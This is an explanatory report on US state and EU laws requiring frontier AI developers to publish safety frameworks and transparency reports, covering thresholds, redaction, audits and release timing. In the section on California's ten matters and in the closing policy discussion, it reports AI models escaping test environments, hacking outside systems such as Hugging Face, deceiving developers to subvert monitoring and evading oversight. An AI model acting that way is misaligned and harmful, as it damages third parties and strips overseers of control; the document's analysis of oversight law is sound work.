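# Publishing frontier AI safety frameworks with model releases: what the law requires and how companies prepare

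## What is a frontier AI safety framework, and how did publishing one become a legal duty?

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a company that builds highly capable AI models explains how it looks for catastrophic risks in them and what it does when it finds one. It covers all of the company's frontier models, including those it has yet to train. Developers report how they applied the framework to a particular model in a separate release document, usually called a system card or model card, which describes the tests they ran, the results, and the safeguards they chose.

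California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require two documents. The first is what these laws call a "frontier AI framework", which California's SB 53 defines as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The second is a "transparency report", which a developer may publish inside a longer system card. The full set of duties applies to a "large frontier developer", which is roughly a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and takes in more than $500 million a year. The European Union asks for comparable documents by a different route.

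Most frameworks rest on a commitment to have specified safeguards in place once a model can do a specified dangerous thing. For example, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had in early 2025. Anthropic's threshold was a model's ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A developer tests for this ability by giving the model tasks drawn from that kind of work and judging how much its answers would really help. A model that reached the threshold needed a package of safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which combined tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) with measures to block weapons-related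 use.

In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and reported a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards. In May it added them to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, a condition that is easier to meet than proof that it did. Google took a different approach with Gemini 2.5 Pro, setting an early-warning line below its actual threshold for cyber attacks. The model crossed only the warning line. The state laws let each company choose its own thresholds and tests.

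### From voluntary policies to law

Companies wrote such policies before any law required them. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, a group of developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge to publish these frameworks. Bommasani and colleagues note that the signatories were also to share further detail with trusted parties such as their home governments. A voluntary pledge does not bind developers that decline to sign it. California's legislature later wrote in its findings to SB 53 that the major developers had made frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. A signatory can also weaken its policy when a competitor pulls ahead, as Anthropic pointed out in a letter supporting the bill.

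California's first attempt at a statute, SB 1047, would have required much more than publication. State Senator Scott Wiener carried the bill in 2024, and it would have applied to models that took 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. A later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), lists SB 1047's requirements. Developers would have needed safety protocols before training began, including the ability to shut a model down completely. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. They would have had to hire outside auditors, and a new state board would have set the auditing standards and updated the law's scope.

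Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that it ignored where a system was used, and he wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems can do. He still called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences, and said the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

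Newsom then asked three academics and policy specialists, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a study of the question. The resulting California Report of June 2025 took no position on any particular bill but argued at length for disclosure, and SB 53 grew out of that argument.

The argument starts from the premise that developers know far more about their models than anyone else does, and that neither the public nor the government can judge a risk that only the developer has measured. To show how wide the gap was, Bommasani and colleagues cited the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they made public. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for how developers reduce those risks, and 15% for a model's effects once in use. As precedents, they cited the tobacco companies, which suppressed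 research on smoking, and the oil companies, whose internal work on climate change did not fully reach policymakers. They added that a government also needs the information to buy AI systems with due care, decide whether further rules are necessary, and target its limited enforcement resources.

Neither the index nor the comparison with tobacco and oil is enough to justify disclosure rules alone. The index measures openness, and a developer with a low score may still run careful tests. The report itself disclaims any suggestion that AI companies share the tobacco and oil industries' motives. Its argument from uncertainty is more persuasive. Experts disagree about whether the gravest risks are months or decades away, and a government may waste effort if it acts too early or be unable to catch up if it acts too late. Disclosure produces useful evidence in either case, and it is less burdensome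 than a ban or a licence if the fears prove exaggerated. The report also concedes that publication can harm security and competition, and that transparency is often insufficient without some means of checking what companies publish, a combination it calls "trust but verify".

SB 53, also Wiener's bill, kept more of the trust than of the verification. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030. Amendments of 5 September 2025, made to meet opponents' concerns, removed them, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed that the lost provision had matched the report's emphasis on independent evaluation. The same round of changes:

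- raised the revenue line for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and left smaller frontier developers with only a brief transparency report;
- took models below the compute threshold out of the bill altogether;
- replaced the Attorney General's power to adjust who is covered with a yearly set of recommendations from the Department of Technology;
- moved assessments of models that a company uses only internally out of public view, so that the state receives confidential summaries;
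- narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm;
- excused false statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, and cut the maximum fine to a tenth of its former size;
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, which leaves outside testers and auditors without them.

The committee called the result a "very light-touch approach". Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, still wanted amendments. They argued, among other things, that the law should apply according to a model's risk, not its developer's size. The California Report, which inspired SB 53, had also cautioned against thresholds based on company size, because a small firm can build an influential and risky model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown. SB 53 departs from the report on this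 point. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025 as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

New York passed its own law, which now has nearly the same text as California's. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version covered developers who had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and she signed those changes into law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the article that the 2025 act created and replaces it with one based on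 California's definitions and duties, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. According to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026), he said at the signing that Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had been unwilling. The Illinois law also follows the California template, but makes one large addition, a yearly audit by an independent third party, which California had dropped ten months earlier. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws together a de facto national standard, since developers of the most advanced models will operate in all three states.

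The EU AI Act predates all three and has a wider reach. It places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and heavier ones on providers of models with "systemic risk", who must assess and reduce that risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out the details and offers a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to writing a safety framework and to giving the EU AI Office, the supervisor within the European Commission, a Model Report on each of their models with systemic risk.

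### Which models and companies the laws cover

All four regimes use training compute to identify the models that matter most. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Ten thousand chips that each sustained 10^15 operations a second would need about 116 days to reach 10^26 operations. Under the state laws, the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

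In the three states, a "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, where a foundation model is one with broad training data, general outputs and many possible uses. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth as many, which the same ten thousand chips would perform in under 12 days. The EU's rules therefore cover more models. Regulators may also bring in a model below that line because of the size of its training data, its measured capabilities or its number of business users, and a scientific panel can alert them to such a model. The state laws don't cover a model under 10^26, however capable it is.

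Only a handful of models exceed the state threshold so far, according to the legal news site Mondaq, whose coverage of the Illinois signing cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The threshold may not keep selecting the right models, because developers have learned to reach a given level of performance with less training and now get much of their improvement from computing power used while a model answers, which the statutory count leaves out. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

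A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. A "large frontier developer" also had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, counting its affiliates, so a small laboratory inside a large corporate group is a large frontier developer. An independent start-up with an equally powerful model and little revenue must publish a transparency report but not a framework. New York's act covers models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

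A framework has to address catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), which follows California's wording almost exactly, defines this as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and a frontier model must play a material part in the harm. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to murder, assault, extortion or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user. The laws exclude harm from information already publicly available in similar form, as well as lawful activity of the federal government. They also exclude slow or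 scattered harms, such as bias or lost jobs, however large the total, because no single incident causes them.

### When each law starts

| Regime | Who is covered | Start dates | Supervising body |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers (above 10^26 operations); fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General enforces |
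| New York, RAISE Act | Same thresholds | 1 January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General enforces |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same thresholds | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General enforces |
| EU AI Act, with the Code | Providers of general-purpose models; heavier duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 | EU AI Office |

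From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement identifying its owners and contacts. From that date, it must also pay a share of the cost of supervision, and whistleblower protections apply. The duty to write, publish and follow a framework begins on 1 January 2028. The audit duty begins on that date or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

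The start dates for transparency reports and incident reports are less clear. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets no separate date for either, so on a plain reading both requirements start in 2027. A summary by Davis Wright Tremaine can be read as putting them in 2028. The plain reading does have an odd result, because a large developer releasing a model in 2027 would have to summarise risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. In practice the developer should already have a framework, because California has required one since January 2026.

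## What must the framework say under each law?

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing how it "approaches" ten matters. The section does not prescribe a test for dangerous abilities or define what counts as an adequate description.

The duty to comply with the framework sets a practical standard for how specific it needs to be. A developer can follow a commitment, and a regulator can prove a breach of it, only if the text states what the developer will do, when, and who decides. The statute's wording alone does not require this much detail.

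*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, shows how specific such passages can be. It draws mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on SB 53. METR does not recommend the text or believe that it reduces risk to an acceptable level, so the example is useful as a guide to drafting but not as a safety standard.

### California's ten matters

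The numbers below match the paragraphs of the statute.

1. The developer must describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. A good passage names each standard and its edition, identifies the parts of the framework that follow it, and explains any part the developer has set aside. The statute does not name a standard or clearly oblige anyone to adopt one.

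2. Thresholds mark the abilities at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The text needs to name the ability, the test for it and the result that counts as crossing the line. METR's August 2025 draft does this for a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own, at no more than the cost of hiring human experts. The measurable line is a model that solves, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. A developer should also defend the link between the danger and the test, since a model might solve set challenges and still fail against a well-defended network. The legal definition of catastrophic risk also includes a model that evades its developer's control, so a framework with thresholds only for weapons and cyberattacks has a gap.

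3. Mitigations have to follow from the results of those assessments. The clearest way to write this is to pair each threshold with its safeguards and with the stage by which they must be in place. In METR's draft, a developer needs security that would stop most malicious attackers from stealing the weights before it develops a model at the cyber threshold. Before it releases one, it needs identity checks on customers who want the advanced cyber functions.

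4. The developer must explain how it reviews its assessments and the adequacy of its mitigations when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Readers should be able to tell who conducts the review, who can refuse approval, and what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. The passage also needs a working definition of extensive use, which the section lacks. One option is to count the employees with access; another is to ask whether the model can change the company's own code.

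5. Third parties come in twice, as assessors of catastrophic risk and as assessors of whether the safeguards work. The developer must describe how it uses them, which is weaker than an explicit duty to hire them. The most informative detail is the access they receive. METR's example offers outside evaluators the most capable versions of a model, its reasoning traces (the intermediate steps it writes out before answering) and versions with minimal safeguards. Without that last kind of access, an evaluator may see only refusals and learn little about what the model could do for someone who got round them.

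6. The framework must cover its own revision, including any criteria that trigger an update. It must also explain how the developer decides that it has modified a model enough to need a new transparency report. The second part deserves care, because the statute largely leaves the meaning of "substantially modified" to the developer. A rule based on further training, new tools or higher scores on tests of dangerous abilities would give product teams something to apply.

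7. Cybersecurity practices must protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". The passage therefore has to deal with employees as well as outside hackers, and with tampering as well as theft. METR's example lists encryption of the weights, limits on unmonitored internal access, and measures against insider threats. A developer can name the kinds of attacker it has prepared for without publishing the configuration of its systems.

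8. For critical safety incidents, the text should explain how staff recognise one, who can restrict or shut down a model, and how the facts reach the people who must notify the state. One listed kind of incident is a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert monitoring. Nobody need be hurt in such a case, so a developer that waits for reports of harm would miss it. The framework should describe the monitoring that would catch it.

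9. Internal governance means the arrangements that make the other commitments happen. METR's example allocates responsibility for oversight, ownership of each risk, support, and assurance (checking that the others have done their work). A public version can give posts instead of personal names. It should still show that the people who check a release decision do not report to the person who wants the release.

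10. The last matter is catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including a model that circumvents oversight. A useful passage states what permissions a model receives inside the company, which actions need human approval, and who reads the logs. METR's example adds tests at set points during development, such as each doubling of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods), and before the developer gives a model new tools or opens it to new teams.

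Events in 2026 exposed a possible gap in the last part of this list. An OpenAI model escaped a controlled test environment and hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI then called for SB 53 to be amended to require developers to monitor models during training or evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security. It also wanted stronger protection against models that circumvent internal security controls.

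The current text may not cover these cases. A company could argue that a safety test is not "internal use", and the cybersecurity paragraph deals with protecting the weights from people but doesn't address protecting outsiders from the model. A careful developer would write its framework to cover training and test environments anyway.

### Where New York and Illinois differ

New York repeats the ten matters almost word for word but changes the instruction that introduces them. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. An approach might be only a general attitude, but "handles" more naturally refers to actual practice. The Attorney General can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to publish "a compliant document", so on a plain reading, a framework that covers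 all ten matters without detail could break the law even if the developer has kept every promise in it.

New York can also add requirements without a new statute. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the Department of Financial Services may adopt rules to implement the act "as needed", while California's law gives its supervising agency no such broad power. The department has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade, so the security of model weights would be a natural first subject for its rules. Until the department issues rules or a court interprets the act, developers have to judge for themselves how much detail their frameworks need.

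Illinois kept California's term "approaches" and the same ten matters, but its yearly audit changes what a prudent developer will write. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the section that contains the framework duty. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including the "designation and empowerment" of the senior staff responsible for them. An auditor would fault a governance passage that names a responsible executive but gives that person no authority. The auditor checks compliance with the law and the company's own framework, but has no power under the act to demand a stricter threshold.

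### What the EU Code requires

The EU Code centres on deciding whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, a decision the states do not require in the same form. Under the Code's commitments, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, a signatory identifies a model's systemic risks, analyses each one, and compares the result with acceptance criteria it has specified. It then decides whether to go ahead with developing, selling or using the model. A California framework must describe thresholds and mitigations, but it need not state how much risk the developer will tolerate after mitigation.

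To identify risks, a company must follow a structured process and describe a scenario for each risk, showing how the harm could come about. The range of risks is wider than under the state laws. Under METR's example, which follows the Code, the company always examines four: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation, such as the targeted deception of large populations. It also reviews harms to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Manipulation of voters, for example, would not normally meet the states' definition of catastrophic risk.

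The signatory's analysis then has five parts: gathering information that isn't specific to the model, evaluating the model, working out how the harm could unfold, estimating the risk, and monitoring the model once it is on the market. METR's example provides for outside evaluators for each identified risk, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe as, or safer than, an existing one.

An adequate passage on risk acceptance would set risk tiers for each scenario, add a margin for uncertainty in the tests, and state what the company will do if a result falls within that margin. METR's August draft includes at least one tier beyond the current models' abilities, so the developer chooses its safeguards before it needs them, when it has less commercial reason to choose weak ones.

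Safety mitigations must keep the risk acceptable throughout a model's life. Security mitigations must protect the model and the physical infrastructure until the signatory publishes the weights or securely deletes them. The Code exempts a model from the security requirements if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. California's paragraph on weight security has no such exemption. The Code also requires defined responsibilities at every level of the organisation, enough resources for the people who hold them, and a "healthy risk culture". Such a culture is hard to verify from a document, but a company can at least describe how staff raise concerns and who must answer them.

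The relevant measure in the Code, as quoted by METR, requires only a "high-level description" of the processes and measures that the signatory has adopted or planned. But the framework itself must be "state-of-the-art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. In the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories also recognise that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Compliance could therefore depend more on the quality of the work behind a framework than on the length of the document.

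The main reader also differs. A signatory to the Code notifies the EU AI Office of its framework and publishes a summarised version only "as necessary", whereas the three states require the company to publish the whole framework on its website, subject to redaction. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act.

| Subject | California, New York and Illinois | EU Code |
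|---|---|---|
| Standard of description | California and Illinois: how the developer "approaches" each matter. New York: "in detail", how it "handles" each | "High-level description" of a "state-of-the-art" framework |
| Risks covered | Catastrophic risk from a single incident | Systemic risks, including harmful manipulation |
| Use of standards | Describe how the framework incorporates national, international and industry standards | Go beyond best practice |
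| Thresholds and acceptance | Capability thresholds of the developer's choosing | Risk acceptance criteria and a decision whether to proceed |
| Safety mitigations | Describe those that follow from the assessments | Keep risk acceptable throughout the model's life |
| Decision to release or use | Describe the review before deployment or extensive internal use | Covers development, market release and use |
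| Outside assessment | Describe the use of third parties; Illinois adds a yearly compliance audit | Outside evaluators for each identified risk, with exceptions, in METR's example |
| Security | Unreleased weights, against insiders and outsiders | Model and infrastructure; exemption for models weaker than a downloadable one |
| Governance | Internal practices that ensure implementation; the Illinois auditor assesses controls | Defined roles, resources and risk culture |
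| Incidents | Describe how the developer identifies and responds to them | Track, document and report serious incidents |
| Internal use | Describe how the developer manages the risk, including evasion of oversight | Part of the decision whether to proceed |
| Revision | Describe the process and any triggers | Update the framework and notify the AI Office |
| Who sees the text | The public, with redactions; the Illinois auditor sees everything | The AI Office; the public gets a summary "as necessary" |

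### What a company may redact

The three states have the same redaction rule. A developer may remove material from a published framework or transparency report when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. Embarrassment and commercial sensitivity short of a trade secret are not grounds for redaction.

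The published version must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. For example, the developer could explain in a note that it removed the questions used in a biological-weapons test because they would help someone plan an attack, and leave the threshold and the result visible. Marking the redaction "confidential" would not be enough. The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years. The statutes do not specify when the five years begin, so it is safest to count from the last day the redacted text was in force.

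Neither California nor New York requires an official to approve redactions in advance, and their redaction rules do not require developers to file the full text with the state. A reader who suspects a company of redacting too much has only the company's own explanation to judge by.

The Illinois act provides a partial check on redactions by requiring that the auditor have access to unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under it. The company may require the auditor to read the material on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. State officials have less access, because the act entitles them on request to the audit report "with redactions". Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports from public-records requests, so the legislature evidently expected officials to hold one sometimes.

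### Flexible or prescriptive contents

The main objection to California's model is that a company can describe an approach without committing to anything. For example, a developer could write in its framework that it considers relevant standards, sets thresholds where appropriate and consults outside experts as needed. That sentence touches on three of the ten matters, but a regulator would struggle to prove that the developer had departed from it.

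Penalties can encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks. National Law Review (2026) notes that the Illinois act could expose a company to liability wherever its practices diverge from its published commitments. California and New York create the same risk by requiring companies to follow their own frameworks. Because a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one, a cautious lawyer has a reason to remove specific numbers.

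Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with ten governance principles on a four-level scale and found only partial or vague alignment. This finding measures the statute against one set of principles and is not evidence about how companies write their frameworks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) makes the more practical complaint that the law requires companies to keep their own commitments but has no systematic way to verify that they do, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Illinois has since addressed part of that complaint with its audit requirement, but California has not.

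Defenders of flexibility reply that fixed technical rules would soon be out of date. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it requires disclosure instead of prescribing technical measures, though a regulated company has an interest in writing its own rules. The one technical number the state laws fix, the threshold of 10^26 operations, supports the defenders' argument, since training compute is already an uncertain guide to what a model can do.

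The case for a flexible statute is also political, because the realistic alternative may have been no statute. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that the heaviest state proposals for frontier models failed while more moderate ones became law. In California, for example, SB 1047 failed and SB 53 passed.

These are good reasons not to write a particular test or score into law, but they do not explain why a law should accept a framework that contains no test or score at all. A legislature could require each developer to state a measurable threshold, identify the official who can stop a release, and set a schedule for testing, while letting the company choose what each one is. Such a rule would not become outdated as models improve. New York's "in detail" requirement is a step in this direction, and its department could go further by regulation.

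Section 22757.12 of California's law requires developers to describe and follow their own methods but sets no level of care those methods must meet. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* overstates the section by describing the catastrophic risk standard as a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate.

California has not settled how much detail a framework must include. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists the level of detail among the early design choices that will shape how the state manages risk for years. According to the report, the law's purpose is to generate evidence for later policy, with companies designing their own practices and government bodies verifying their claims.

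That purpose implies a minimum level of detail, though not a format. Officials cannot verify a claim that no evidence could contradict, and they learn little from comparing two frameworks that both promise appropriate safeguards. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the report and also helped lead the 2025 California Report, has moved to Anthropic. His co-author Michael Chen has moved to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' reports. Both now have a direct stake in how much detail is required. The office lacks New York's broad rulemaking power, so a binding standard of detail in California would probably have to come from the legislature or a court case.

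On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom released recommendations under which the state, not the companies, would set baseline standards for all AI developers, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Companies would also have to undergo independent safety testing during training, development and deployment, and the state could order an emergency shutdown. The proposals followed dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. If the legislature adopted the proposals, a developer would have to ensure that its methods met the state's minimum standards, as well as describe and follow them.

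## What must be published or filed when a new model is released?

For each new model, a company must prepare documents in addition to its standing framework. California requires a transparency report by the time the developer deploys the model, and New York and Illinois take the same approach. In the EU, the developer must publish a summary of its training data and, if it has signed the Code, give the AI Office an account of the model's risks. California also collects filings on models that companies use internally, including unreleased ones.

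### What goes into a transparency report

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish seven items with a new model:

- the address of its website;
- a way for a person to communicate with it;
- the model's release date;
- the languages the model supports;
- the modalities of its output, such as text, images or audio;
- its intended uses;
- any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on its use.

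None of these items concerns safety testing. A start-up with revenue of $400 million and a model as capable as any on the market could meet the duty in one page, without disclosing whether it had tested the model's ability to help with biological weapons. It would still break the law if it made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, so it has some reason to avoid the subject.

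The contact mechanism must let "a natural person" reach the developer, but the section doesn't require a reply, so a monitored email address would probably do. "Generally applicable" restrictions are presumably terms that bind all users or a whole class of them, so a clause that one customer negotiated would not need to appear.

A large frontier developer must add summaries of four more matters:

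- the assessments of catastrophic risk from the model that it conducted under its framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved;
- the other steps it took to fulfil the framework for this model.

These four summaries depend heavily on the framework. A developer that commits to few assessments in its framework has little to summarise. If a developer commits to an outside evaluation before every release, readers can check the third summary to see whether it kept that commitment. A developer that made no such commitment could truthfully report that it used no outside evaluation.

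Compliance teams should work from the statute, not summaries of it. A client alert from the law firm Goodwin (2025) separates the two lists clearly but leaves the website address out of the first. A shorter list from National Law Review also omits languages and restrictions on use. These omissions are minor in an overview, but a company that used either summary as its checklist could publish an incomplete report.

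### When a system card counts as the report

Under the text enacted by the California Legislature, a developer that publishes the required information "as part of a larger document, including a system card or model card" is deemed to comply. The section also encourages, but does not require, disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice.

The rule covers only information that the card contains. A 200-page system card with excellent safety tests but no list of supported languages would still not meet the requirements in the first list.

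The rule applies to each paragraph separately, so a developer could arguably put the seven basic items on a product page and the four risk summaries in a system card. But the section also requires large developers to include the summaries "in the transparency report" that contains the basic items, so publishing both in one document is safer. Splitting the seven items among a launch post, a help page and the terms of service would be harder to defend, because no single larger document would contain them all.

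Companies often publish several documents for one release, which can leave readers unsure which one is the transparency report required by law. OpenAI, for example, published a safety overview of its model GPT-6 Astra alongside the full system card. The overview gives broad conclusions, such as Astra responding more safely to difficult requests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refers readers to the card for more detail. The statute doesn't require companies to label the report, but they must publish it clearly and conspicuously. A line at the top of the card identifying it as the transparency report would help.

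### What counts as deploying a model

The report is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment. Under California's definitions, reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets an outside party use, modify or copy the model, or combine it with other software. The definition sets no minimum number of users and does not require payment or a public launch.

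An exception applies to access given to a third party "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. It clearly covers most testing by outside specialists. For example, METR (2026) had access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 over ten business days before release to test its abilities. Anthropic did not have to publish a transparency report before METR started.

It is less clear whether the exception covers trials by prospective customers. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) quotes a developer at the software company Clio who let the model work unattended for over 18 hours across six of the company's code repositories. Deloitte Consulting measured how many known bugs the model caught in code reviews. Deloitte's trial looks like an evaluation, but Clio's could be both an evaluation and useful work, and the definition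 does not specify whether the model developer's or the customer's purpose matters. A model developer that relies on the exception should state the purpose in the trial agreement, collect the customer's findings, and end the trial on a fixed date. It would have a weaker case if it charged normal prices and let the customer put the model into production.

#### The staged release of GPT-6 Astra

The September 2026 release of Astra is a useful test of the timing rule because OpenAI opened access in stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported on 3 September that the model would go first to a limited set of organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access. Paying ChatGPT users and API developers (who connect their own software to the model) would get it "in the coming days". OpenAI's announcement, quoted the same day in Willison's *GPT-6 Astra*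 (2026), described the first stage as "rolling out today".

Under the definition, OpenAI appears to have deployed the model on 3 September, because the first organisations to receive it were third parties who received it for use. If deployment meant general release, OpenAI could have published its report some days later. The exception for evaluation fits poorly. According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), OpenAI limited the first stage to businesses so that they could address vulnerabilities. A business that uses Astra to find weaknesses in its own systems is not primarily evaluating Astra.

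OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, so OpenAI met the deadline on either reading. If it had waited until the later deadline, Astra's first users would have had the model for days without a published account of its risks, even though it was the first model OpenAI had rated "critical" for cybersecurity under its own framework.

The wider release did not obviously require a second report, because giving more people the same model does not make it new or modified. But the first report can become inaccurate if different restrictions apply to the new users. A developer planning a staged release can avoid this by describing each stage and its conditions in the original card.

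OpenAI revised the card on 9 September. It clarified which of its alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model behaves as its developer intends) it had constructed after training. It also said more about their limits, including that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. California's section has no procedure for correcting a transparency report. Given the ban on misleading statements, correcting an unclear passage is surely better than leaving it, but a required summary added six days after deployment would still be late. OpenAI's dated change log at least lets readers tell the later revisions from the original.

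### When an updated model needs a new report

California requires a report for a "new frontier model" and for "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law largely leaves each large developer to define the second phrase in its framework, but smaller frontier developers have no framework in which to define it.

AB 2013, a 2024 California law on disclosing training data, treats a generative AI system as substantially modified when an update materially changes its functionality or performance, including through retraining or fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples to change how a model behaves). That definition does not control SB 53, but a court could find it persuasive, and a developer subject to both laws would have trouble explaining why an update was substantial under only one of them.

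As a practical test, a developer can check whether the change makes any part of the previous report wrong. If a model can now produce video, or has crossed a capability threshold it used to fall below, users are relying on an outdated report and the developer should publish a new one. This test may be stricter than the statute requires, since adding support for one language would trigger it. A developer could handle such small changes with a dated correction.

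**Fine-tuning by the developer.** Fine-tuning counts towards the 10^26 threshold, so an update can push a model over it for the first time. For a model already over the threshold, the amount of extra computing power is a poor measure of whether the change is substantial, because a short training run can make a model stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer needs to rerun its risk tests to know how much has changed.

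On a plain reading, a hospital that lightly fine-tunes a frontier model does not become a frontier developer, because it has not itself used enough computing power to reach the threshold. The original developer should still consider such changes when it assesses the model, because making a model available for "modification" is one form of deployment.

The law may treat a small model differently depending on how the developer made it from a large one. If the developer compresses the large model, it has modified an existing frontier model, and the computing power used to train that model still counts. If it trains a small model from scratch on the large model's answers, a technique called distillation, the statutory count does not clearly include the computing power used to train the large one. The small model might then fall below the threshold and need no report, even though distillation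 can transfer many of the larger model's abilities. Anthropic treats distillation by outsiders as a security concern, and Help Net Security describes a safeguard in Opus 5.5 that makes it harder to copy the model this way.

Anthropic also publishes system cards for its less capable models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, which did not advance the company's capability frontier, rates the model's alignment risk as very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. A developer that skipped the assessment because it had already released a stronger model would have missed that increase. California requires such a card only if the less capable model itself exceeds the compute threshold.

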